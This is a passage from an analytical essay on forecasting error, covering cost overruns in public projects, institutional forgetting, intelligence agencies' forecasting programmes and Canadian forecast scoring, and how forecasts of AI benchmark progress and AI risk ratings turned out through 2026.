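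The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, concluded from its past reports that over-optimism persisted in public projects even though Treasury guidance covered it. Auditors tend to investigate projects in trouble, so their reports cannot show how common over-optimism was. The Department for Transport also commissioned a project on the subject, for which the Behavioural Insights Team (2018) reviewed research on optimism, sunk costs and groupthink.

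### Evidence from Norway, Denmark and the United States

Since 2000, Norway has required independent consultants to check the cost estimates of large public projects before parliament approves the money. The economists James Odeck, Morten Welde and Gro Holst Volden compared road projects from before and after this change and reported smaller overruns after it. The room for improvement may have been modest, since an earlier study by Odeck, cited by Chapman, found an average overrun of 7.9% and a median of 2% across 620 Norwegian roads from 1992 to 1995. Because the review happens just before the vote, it also comes too late if ministers have already committed to a road based on a much lower early estimate.

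The accounting scholar Tim Neerup Themsen studied a Danish rail project whose planners used reference class forecasting and still got the cost wrong. One miss does not refute the method, since a client who accepts a 20% risk of going over budget should expect it to happen on one project in five. But the case suggests that we should not judge a forecast by whether planners followed the procedure, because they can follow every step and still use an unsuitable reference class or a poor base estimate.

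The United States has reformed its weapons buying many times. David McNicol of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, examined whether these reforms or budget conditions better explained the growth in weapons costs. He found that budget conditions mattered more, and that programmes approved when money was tight tended to have larger cost increases later. Strategic misrepresentation fits this pattern better than simple optimism, which should be about as strong in lean years as in generous ones. Officials competing for a small budget have more reason to put forward or accept a low estimate, and a reform that only changes the approval process would leave that reason in place. But tight budgets can also raise costs directly, for instance by forcing the Pentagon to buy fewer aircraft each year at a higher price.

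McNicol's result is another reason for caution about the English road evidence. England's reform coincided with a change in the economy, so some of the difference between before and after may be due to the economy rather than the reform.

### The dispute over causes

Flyvbjerg attributes most overruns to optimism and strategic misrepresentation. He and his colleagues argue that honest technical mistakes should have become rarer as forecasting techniques improved, yet overruns did not shrink. Chapman applies the same reasoning to English roads, where accuracy did improve, and infers that poor technique and management may have caused much of the earlier error. Neither inference is secure, because honest mistakes can last for decades if feedback is slow, and deliberate misrepresentation can decline if officials scrutinise estimates more closely.

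The construction researcher Peter Love and his colleagues dispute the size and cause of the overruns. They argue that many apparent overruns come from changes to a project's scope, from comparing the final cost with too early an estimate, and from unrepresentative data. If planners first estimate that a bridge will cost £50 million, then add a lane and get approval at £80 million, and the bridge costs £84 million, the overrun is 68% against the first estimate but 5% against the approved one.

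Flyvbjerg conceded part of this in his 2004 guidance. He called changes of scope an important cause of higher costs, and admitted that he had included projects because data were available, not by random selection. But he measured overruns from the estimate made at the decision to build wherever possible, and where that estimate was missing he usually used a later one, which makes an overrun look smaller. He also argued that the true overruns were probably larger than his data showed, because managers with bad records had reason to withhold them, which is plausible, though he had little evidence for it. Chapman's complete set of English roads avoids the sampling problem, but it covers only one kind of project in one country.

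The two sides' explanations call for different remedies. An honest optimist should forecast better with a reference class and has no reason to resist it. Someone who deliberately underestimates costs will look for a way around the correction, so making promoters pay for overruns would be more effective. Flyvbjerg found in interviews with British officials that local authorities generally did not pay for overruns on the major schemes they proposed, and that the government had never cancelled an approved scheme for overspending. He recommended that local authorities share the extra cost. If Love is right, a larger budget may just pay for more additions, and governments would do better to settle the design and investigate the ground before approving a price.

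In their 2021 review, De Reyck and colleagues proposed a sensible compromise on changes in scope. A project that changes substantially should return for approval with a new estimate. If it does not have to return, its original budget should allow for the changes that such projects usually undergo. For example, a bridge's budget should allow for an extra lane if most bridge projects add one.

Better records could settle part of the dispute. If builders priced every later addition separately, researchers could subtract the additions from the final cost and see how much of the overrun remained. Love's account implies that little would remain, while Flyvbjerg's implies that a good deal would. The remainder could still come from honest optimism or from deliberately low estimates. To help tell these apart, researchers could use McNicol's approach and check whether the error grows when promoters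 have more to gain from a low estimate.

### Ways to defeat a corrective rule

A promoter can weaken the correction by putting a project in a class with a smaller addition. Flyvbjerg's guidance groups guided buses on wheels with roads, and guided buses on tracks with railways. At a 20% risk of overrun, a £100 million scheme needs a budget of £132 million as a road and £157 million as a railway, so the promoter of an unusual design can lower the estimate by £25 million by arguing that it resembles a road. HM Treasury similarly separates "standard" civil engineering, with an upper addition of 44%, from "non-standard", with 66%. It would be safer for someone with no stake in the project to choose the class before seeing how each option affects the budget.

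Promoters can also accept the class but argue for a smaller percentage. According to an article on an LSE blog, this happened with High Speed 2 (HS2), a planned railway from London to the north of England. Officials repeatedly set the optimism adjustment too low, arguing that they had already identified the relevant risks. The estimated cost rose from about £50 billion to £106 billion by 2020, though inflation and design changes may explain part of the increase. The Department for Transport itself says that detailed risk assessments, informed by past costs, replaced percentage additions for HS2.

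Risk assessments have some value, although they omit risks nobody has thought of and listing a risk does not reduce its cost. At Network Rail, estimates based on them needed further additions of only 4% to 18%, depending on the stage. A department could reasonably accept a smaller addition from a team whose earlier risk assessments had proved accurate. Oxford Global Projects suggests making both kinds of estimate and investigating any gap between them, which might reveal risks that the project team has misunderstood.

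A corrective rule fails after approval if managers spend contingency their projects don't need. If two roads have budgets of £115 million each, and one needs £105 million and the other £125 million, together they fit the budget exactly. But if the first manager finds uses for the spare £10 million, the pair will overrun by £10 million even though the forecast was right. De Reyck and colleagues therefore advised against adding the correction to a project's own budget. They recommended using it to check that the project is still worthwhile at the higher cost, and keeping the money in a reserve shared between projects. Norway does something similar. The agency that builds a project gets a target near the median estimate, and the ministry controls the rest of the sum that parliament has approved.

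Finally, promoters can anticipate the correction. If officials will add 15% and reject anything above £100 million, a promoter can submit an estimate of £86 million. The percentage came from estimates made before the rule existed, so it will be too small once promoters lower their estimates to offset it. An organisation can detect this only if it records the basic estimate, the addition and the final cost separately. Network Rail had combined the first two, so De Reyck and colleagues could not tell whether its estimators had become more or less optimistic since the rules began.

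## Case studies of staff turnover, lost lessons and abandoned methods

An organisation can lose a correction that works when the people who understand it leave. Scholars of government call this institutional amnesia. Forecasters are especially vulnerable to it because they may wait years to learn how a forecast turned out, and by then many of the people who could explain the error have left.

### How quickly departures erase a lesson

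Suppose an office discovers that its cost estimates run 20% too low, but nobody writes this down. If 25% of the staff leave each year and everyone is equally likely to leave, the share of the original staff remaining after t years is 0.75ᵗ, or about 24% after five years. If the office estimated the cost of a railway that took twelve years to build, only about 3% of the estimators would still work there when it was finished.

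| Staff leaving each year | Remaining after 2 years | After 5 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 28% |
| 15% | 72% | 44% | 14% |
| 25% | 56% | 24% | 3% |

One person who remembers the lesson may be enough, if colleagues listen. In a team of ten with 25% annual turnover, the chance that at least one original member remains is 93% after five years but only 28% after twelve. Handovers also help. If half of those who leave teach the lesson to their successors, and the successors do the same, people who know it will still hold 51% of the posts after five years.

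An average turnover rate can mislead, because people leave some posts much faster than others. If half the staff never leave and the other half each have a 50% chance of leaving each year, turnover starts at 25%, but about 52% of the original staff remain after five years. The office will still lose the lesson quickly if its estimators are in the high-turnover half.

### Evidence of forgetting

Researchers have measured forgetting most directly in production. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) analyzed a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania. Each pizza cost less to make as the stores gained experience, but the knowledge behind the saving depreciated rapidly.

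To measure such forgetting, economists can replace the total number of pizzas ever made with a stock of knowledge that shrinks over time:

Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ,

where K is the stock, q is the week's output and λ is the share of knowledge that survives from one week to the next. If λ is 1, the store forgets nothing. If λ is 0.9 and output is steady, the stock levels off at ten weeks' output, and costs stop falling however long the store stays open. Suppose the store then closes for ten weeks. Its stock of knowledge falls to 35% of its earlier level, and if costs respond to experience as they did in the aircraft factories described earlier, the first pizzas after reopening cost 40% more to make. (The value of λ is illustrative.)

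The stores show that an organisation can forget quickly, but their rate of forgetting cannot be applied to a forecasting office. Forecasters get less practice, which could make them forget faster, but a rule such as "add 20% to the first estimate" is much easier to write down than the skill of running a busy kitchen.

Failures may teach more lasting lessons than successes. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), the management scholars Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai concluded that organisations that launch rockets learned more from their failures than from their successes. Desai said in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that knowledge from failure "stuck around for years", while knowledge from success was often fleeting.

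The statistical method behind this conclusion has a serious flaw. Studies of this kind usually predict the result of each launch from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that this can produce apparent learning where there is none. Suppose a rocket has a constant 1% chance of failing on each launch. Each run of successes ends in a failure, so among launches with the same number of earlier failures, the one that fails always has the most earlier successes. This makes earlier successes appear to raise the chance of failure. Because the true chance is constant, the estimates offset this by making earlier failures appear to lower it, which looks like learning.

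Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 sets of random results with no learning in them, and the usual method showed statistically significant learning in most of them. They then applied the same method to nearly 112,000 American liver transplants. The results suggested that hospitals learned from deaths, but the apparent effect was about half as large as in the random data.

When Bennett and Snyder looked only at the most recent operations, they no longer found evidence of learning. After a patient died within a day of surgery, the risk for the next patient at the same hospital rose from roughly 1% to nearly 2%. Earlier deaths made no clear difference. But transplants at a hospital were on average about nine days apart, so even the ten previous operations covered only about three months. A hospital that redesigned its procedures after a long inquiry might improve too late for this test to detect.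 Bennett and Snyder did not claim to have refuted the rocket study, whose details differ from their simulations, but their work makes the claim that lessons from failure last longer much less secure.

### Unrecorded, unread and non-binding lessons

An organisation may also fail to use a lesson while everyone who learned it is still there. On one flight of the space shuttle Atlantis, insulation broke off and damaged a booster rocket. Atlantis completed its mission, and Desai said there was little follow-up. When insulation later broke off the shuttle Columbia, the shuttle was destroyed and its crew of seven died, and investigators recommended 29 changes. Desai attributed the difference in response to NASA having classed the Atlantis flight as a success. An organisation that investigates only its failures will have no record of the near misses that could have warned it.

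A written record helps only if it reaches the person making the decision. Evirgen, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *Executives Know the Biases. So Why Do They Still Repeat Mistakes?*, describe how the mining company Rio Tinto destroyed a 46,000-year-old Aboriginal site in Western Australia in 2020 to expand an iron ore mine. A report the company commissioned in 2014 had identified the site's immense historical and cultural importance. Someone needed to show the report to the managers who approved the blast, if they had not seen it. If they had read it and gone ahead, the company needed a rule that stopped work until someone had answered its findings.

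People can also read a lesson, agree with it and leave their forecast unchanged, as the OBR did with its productivity assumption in March 2025. Better filing would not have helped, but it might have helped to require the OBR's economists to correct the forecast by a stated amount or explain in writing why they had not.

A body that wants to remember its errors therefore has to find out where it is losing the lessons. An archive cannot preserve lessons that staff never record, and a reminder does little when staff already know the lesson but have no duty to act on it.

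### A forecasting programme that American intelligence did not adopt

US intelligence agencies paid for one of the best-tested forecasting methods and then hardly used it. In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, began a competition to find better ways of combining many people's predictions about world affairs. Several research teams recruited volunteers and designed algorithms to combine their probability estimates. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They gave volunteers the short training described earlier, put some into teams, and gave extra weight to the forecasts of superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier rounds.

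Giving some forecasters extra weight makes sense only if their accuracy lasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which Tetlock co-wrote, examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years and found that skill was surprisingly consistent. If the best scores had come from luck, the leaders in one period would have been close to average in the next. Participants tended to forecast better if they were more open-minded, knew more about politics or worked in teams that discussed their reasons.

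The agencies also ran a prediction market on their classified network from 2010. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A $0.60 price for a contract that pays $1 implies a probability of about 60%. The agencies' market used points instead of money and collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*.

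*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the prediction market with ordinary intelligence reports, using 99 forecasts from 41 reports. The reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each passage implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the outcome. For example, if an event happened and the report implied a 60% chance, the market would typically have been at about 71%.

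This result does not show that the market beat the analysts' judgement. Mandel (2019) pointed out in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* that the five readers had also given their own probabilities, and that these were as accurate as the market's. Much of the market's advantage may therefore have come from the reports' vague wording. The market may also have had newer information. Readers sometimes saw a report months after its publication, but Stastny and Lehner compared their estimates with the market price on the day they responded. Stastny and Lehner tried to allow for this by also asking readers what the report implied in light of later events.

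The Good Judgment Project's forecasts were more accurate than the prediction market's, and its method was easier to use, since participants could just state a probability. Yet none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include such forecasts in finished intelligence reports. One interviewee estimated that analysts had cited the prediction market in only 10 to 20 finished reports during its existence.

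No agency took permanent responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for senior officials, took charge of it for a time but then returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their research mandate, and funding ended in 2020. The agencies still knew about the method. They had circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material among their analysts, and Tetlock had co-written a popular book about the results.

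### Why the agencies let the method go

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the projects, and classified their explanations under five headings:

| Explanation | Interviewees | Typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 14 | Policymakers did not find numerical probabilities useful |
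| Doubts about accuracy | 12 | Analysts and policymakers did not know the method's record |
| Difficulty of use | 2 | Busy analysts had no time to experiment |
| Lack of transparency | 2 | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

Some comments support the theory that a bias survives because people benefit from having no record. One interviewee thought middle managers would be apprehensive "because it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another described crowd forecasting as a threat to the hierarchy because it gave junior and senior analysts an equal say. But one analyst's reason was simply that he didn't know the method was valuable. He had assumed the participants were bored colleagues without a real job.

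The policymakers' lack of interest may have been partly reasonable. One interviewee said most important decisions do not depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. Some do, however. A precaution that costs £30 million and would prevent a £100 million loss is worth taking at 40% but not at 20%. A stronger objection was that a market produces a number without the reasoning behind it, so an official who disagrees with the number has nothing to examine.

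Many interviewees thought the method needed a senior "champion" who would ask to see the forecasts and find money for them. This would have given analysts a reason to use the forecasts, but made the method depend on one person staying in the job. At 25% annual turnover, a given official has a 58% chance of leaving within three years. A formal duty should outlast any one champion. When asked, 60% of the interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

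These interviews recorded opinions, so they cannot establish what caused the agencies to drop the method. Samotin and colleagues found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and people who liked the method may have been too ready to blame bureaucracy for its failure. Staff turnover was not among the five explanations, so the study provides little evidence of how much it mattered. The finding that no office had a duty to continue the work is better supported, because it matches the market's administrative history.

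American intelligence agencies had tried before to improve how they expressed uncertainty. James Marchio, who has evaluated intelligence analysis for the US government, describes in a 2014 CIA journal article how a directive from President Nixon drove five years of reforms in the 1970s. When the article was published, the agencies still had no agreed definition of analytic uncertainty. Marchio has since written a book on the decade's reforms and why their lessons remain relevant.

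### How a Canadian division kept score

A Canadian intelligence unit started scoring its forecasts without a large research programme. Alan Barnes, who directed the Middle East and Africa analysts in the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, gave his division a standard set of terms with numerical equivalents, so that "very unlikely" meant a 10% chance and "almost certain" meant 90%. Analysts recorded the numbers in internal drafts but left them out of the reports they sent to officials. David Mandel, a behavioural scientist, recalled in the magazine Policy Options in 2014 that Barnes was already checking how events had turned out when they met, and that Mandel offered to do the statistics.

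*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) analysed 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made over about six years. In 94% of cases, the analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074. Using the events' overall frequency as the forecast every time would have scored 0.240.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened even more often than they said, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes showed that the division could have corrected this with a simple conversion table, for example by changing 75% to 90%. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies would have fallen from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But they tested the table on the same forecasts they derived it from, so it would probably work less well on new ones.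 The table also changed 90% to 100%, which is risky for an agency that warns of wars.

Agencies without such a record may correct their analysts in the wrong direction, because they cannot know which way to correct a bias they have not measured. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, noted that intelligence training warns against overconfidence and almost ignores underconfidence. Heeding that warning would have made the Canadian analysts less accurate, because they were already underconfident, but it would have suited the officials in Friedman's study, who were badly overconfident. Friedman's officials judged a wide range of statements on the spot, whereas the Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager.

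The Canadian scores may make forecasting look easier than it is. The analysts chose what to predict, and it takes little skill to forecast that two countries will probably not start a war in the next six months. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned against comparing such results with earlier studies in which experts did much worse. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened. When they included these with partial scores, the average Brier score worsened only slightly, to 0.090.

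Barnes had advantages that the American projects lacked. He ran the division, so he could make recording a probability part of writing a report, and he did not need to persuade another agency to take over the work. Keeping the numbers internal may also have made them less threatening to analysts. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites Barnes's observation that Canadian analysts were reluctant to express uncertainty in numbers, partly because they found the numbers hard to calculate and feared they would mislead.

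British intelligence avoids numerical probabilities for a similar reason. According to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, words such as "unlikely" prevent readers from thinking a judgement is more precise than it is. But when Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal categories in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the forecasts consistently became less accurate. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that accuracy fell substantially further when readers interpreted the verbal terms for themselves. The Canadian officials who received Barnes's reports without the numbers may have lost accuracy in the same way.

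Vague wording makes forecasts harder to score, but not impossible. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, scored ten published intelligence products by estimating the probabilities that their wording implied, and found them reasonably well calibrated. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, later examined 3,622 Canadian forecasts but could score only the 2,013 whose wording they could convert into numbers. It takes much less work for analysts to record a number when they make a forecast than for researchers to reconstruct it years later.

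The Canadian work shows that an office can score its forecasts for years, but not that scoring improved them. Mandel and Barnes measured accuracy after the fact and did not compare it before and after the analysts received their results. The practice does not seem to have spread widely, since Mandel and Irwin reported in 2021 that most intelligence organisations still did not track their accuracy. If the Canadian scoring depended on Barnes's interest and Mandel's willingness to do the statistics, it could, like other lessons, have been lost when either of them left.

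### What executives say about repeated mistakes

Business leaders also connect repeated mistakes with turnover. Evirgen and colleagues interviewed executives, asked some of them to comment on the initial findings, and then surveyed 120 senior executives worldwide. When asked for the main cause of executive mistakes, 46% chose short-term thinking, 23% poor organisational culture, 12% pressure to be right, 10% a habit of carrying on as usual, and 9% poor handling of people affected by the company's decisions.

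Shorter tenures can encourage short-term thinking even if everybody remembers the past perfectly. An executive who expects to leave in three years has little reason to worry about a loss six years away. Lost memory is a separate problem. One executive complained, "There's no inheritance of painful experiences," and suggested that former leaders mentor current ones. This might pass on lessons that nobody wrote down, but the mentors could also pass on flattering memories of their own records, like those Huffman and colleagues found among store managers.

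The survey is weak evidence of what causes mistakes. Nobody compared the executives' answers with their companies' decisions or forecasts. Executives also have a motive to blame short-term pressure or company culture instead of their own judgement. Evirgen and colleagues report that 94% of respondents said the five causes resonated strongly with their experience, but the list is so broad that most people would recognise their workplace in it. Turnover was not one of the five options, so the survey cannot show how often executives consider turnover the main cause.

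### When turnover helps

Departures can also remove people who are committed to an old forecast. After two crashes, Boeing's leaders at first defended the safety of the 737 Max, and Evirgen and colleagues argue that taking this position publicly made it harder to reverse. A successor could have changed course without admitting a personal mistake. The *Investor Memory* experiments suggested that someone who did not make the original choice is also likely to remember its results more accurately.

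In 2017 a former Uber engineer described sexual harassment at the company and its poor response. An investigation led many senior executives to resign, including the chief executive, and Uber brought in new leaders, training and better ways to report complaints. Evirgen and colleagues credit these changes with a slow improvement in the company's culture. But Uber introduced them together, so we cannot tell how much the new leaders contributed. Uber also investigated before it replaced its executives, which gave the new leaders a record of what had gone wrong.

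Dismissing people right after a failure may destroy that record. Desai warned that managers sometimes fire staff, or replace a whole workforce, when they should be studying the failure. The remaining employees will also have more reason to hide the next failure.

Experienced staff may be better forecasters as well. Given one event that happened and one that did not, the senior Canadian analysts would have assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 95% of the time, and junior analysts 91%. Experience may not have caused the whole difference, because weaker analysts may have left before becoming senior. An office could keep its experienced forecasters for their skill and get a fresh view by asking someone who had no part in an old forecast to decide whether it still holds.

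## How forecasts of AI progress and AI risk have turned out

Forecasts about AI are easier to score than most intelligence reports because many concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with published results. Forecasters can often learn within a year how far off they were. Since 2022, the most common error has been underestimating how quickly AI systems would improve. Forecasts of how society would respond to AI have a more mixed record.

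### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute held in 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four AI outcomes that occurred had seemed unlikely to both groups:

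| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

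All four outcomes are hard to attribute to luck. However closely they were linked, the chance of all four happening could not exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the experts'. But the same advances in language models drove all four, so they amount to far fewer than four independent tests. The institute also chose to highlight these four from a larger set of resolved questions about AI progress.

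Forecasters underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about some other technologies. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. A general distrust of new technology therefore cannot explain the errors about AI.

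Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule.

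The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term warnings to trust most. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the danger by 2100. The superforecasters' larger errors on AI therefore do not show that their lower estimates of catastrophe are wrong.

### Forecasts for 2025

A second set of forecasts came from people who already expected rapid progress. Around the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and helped to analyse the results, their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close:

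| Benchmark | Best score when forecasting began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

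Four of the five outcomes were above the forecast. With an unbiased forecaster, at least four of five would be above the forecast about 19% of the time, so these results alone do not establish a bias. The only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Epoch AI read some participants' reasons and suspected that many had not extended the existing trend. Others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because such scores would attract scrutiny.

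The participants did worse on revenue. Their median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey listed the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, based partly on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By December 2024 the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose nearly fivefold in a year.

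### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Participants in the same survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels, from low to critical. Participants gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same increase for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown. Both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, from medium to high, though participants had given this only a 30% chance. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

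The forecasts on the three answered questions had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time. Most of the error came from the miss on the biological question. A model could reach the high level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many participants argued that the first was too difficult, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released in late 2025, seems to have met the second condition. People who focus on the harder of two alternative conditions will tend to underestimate the chance that either is met.

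According to Epoch AI, both superforecasters and biology experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk from AI also drastically underestimated how much help language models could provide.

These forecasts are about what a model could help someone do, so nobody can infer from them how many people will try or succeed. OpenAI's ratings also involve its own judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The long-range forecasts of catastrophe have not yet been scored, and even after a century without a catastrophe, people could still disagree about how likely one had been.

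### Extrapolating FrontierMath

Since simple trends did so well in the 2022 tournament, it is worth seeing how one would have performed on a benchmark that later moved very quickly. FrontierMath consists of original problems that take research mathematicians hours or days. The best score was 2% in late 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Adding another 39 points would give about 79% for the end of 2026, and a year later the forecast would pass 100%. A better method extends the odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved:

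next year's odds = this year's odds × (this year's odds ÷ last year's odds).

A score of 2% gives odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020. At 40.7% the odds are about 0.686, which is 33.6 times as high. Multiplying by 33.6 again gives odds of about 23, or a score of 96%.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, for odds of 0.316. If the year began there, the odds rose only 2.17-fold during 2025, and the same method gives a much lower forecast:

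| Starting score | Growth in odds during 2025 | Forecast for September 2026 | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33.6 times | 91% | 96% |
| 24% | 2.17 times | 55% | 60% |

By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The lower baseline therefore gave a good but slightly too cautious forecast, while the forecast from the higher baseline was far too low.

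A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have defended either choice. The 24% was the more recent score, but OpenAI had measured it itself, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* warns that OpenAI's early results may have come from a set of 180 problems instead of 290. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes. The same review reports that AI Digest's participants who answered before the o3 announcement had a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024. The survey's 40% forecast was accurate in large part because other participants answered after seeing the new score.

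The benchmark also changed during the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) dates the new version to 12 June 2026 and reports that it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed 5, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Before these changes, a model might have been marked wrong for correctly solving a faulty problem, so the 94% and the 40.7% are not strictly comparable.

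As an extreme case, suppose no model ever got credit for any of the 128 faulty problems, and that they made up the same share of every earlier test. Models would then have solved 3.5%, 42% and 71% of the sound problems, instead of 2%, 24% and 40.7% of all problems. Extending the odds from these adjusted scores gives 99% for the end of 2026 from the lower baseline and 89% from the higher one, which shrinks the gap between the two forecasts from 36 points to 10. Many of the errors probably didn't keep models from getting credit, so the true adjustment should be smaller. Still, some of the apparent leap in 2026 may have come from better marking.

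Even with the corrections, AI mastered the benchmark much sooner than most people expected. FrontierMath also has a harder set of problems, Tier 4. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last of the Tier 4 problems that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

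### Forecasters who saw the earlier misses

In September 2025, the institute published its finding that forecasters had underestimated AI. Its later surveys show whether forecasts improved. Since mid-2025, it has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

In November and December 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. It solved five problems to reach that score. However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth nearly seven points, and that earlier models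 had between them already solved three.

The panel's next miss was on the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes four times out of five. On 20 April 2026 the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

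The experts seem to have expected progress to return to its old pace. For the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days left in the year, it would have to double about every 216 days. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that METR's horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 135 days in 2025. At the faster rate, 1.5 hours would have grown to about 5.6 by the end of 2026. Greenblatt's estimates may not apply exactly, since METR also measures a horizon at 50% reliability, which can grow at a different rate. The OBR made a similar error about productivity.

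The panel has revised its longer-term views slightly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. A 7 on this scale is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and an 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' by 0.39 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

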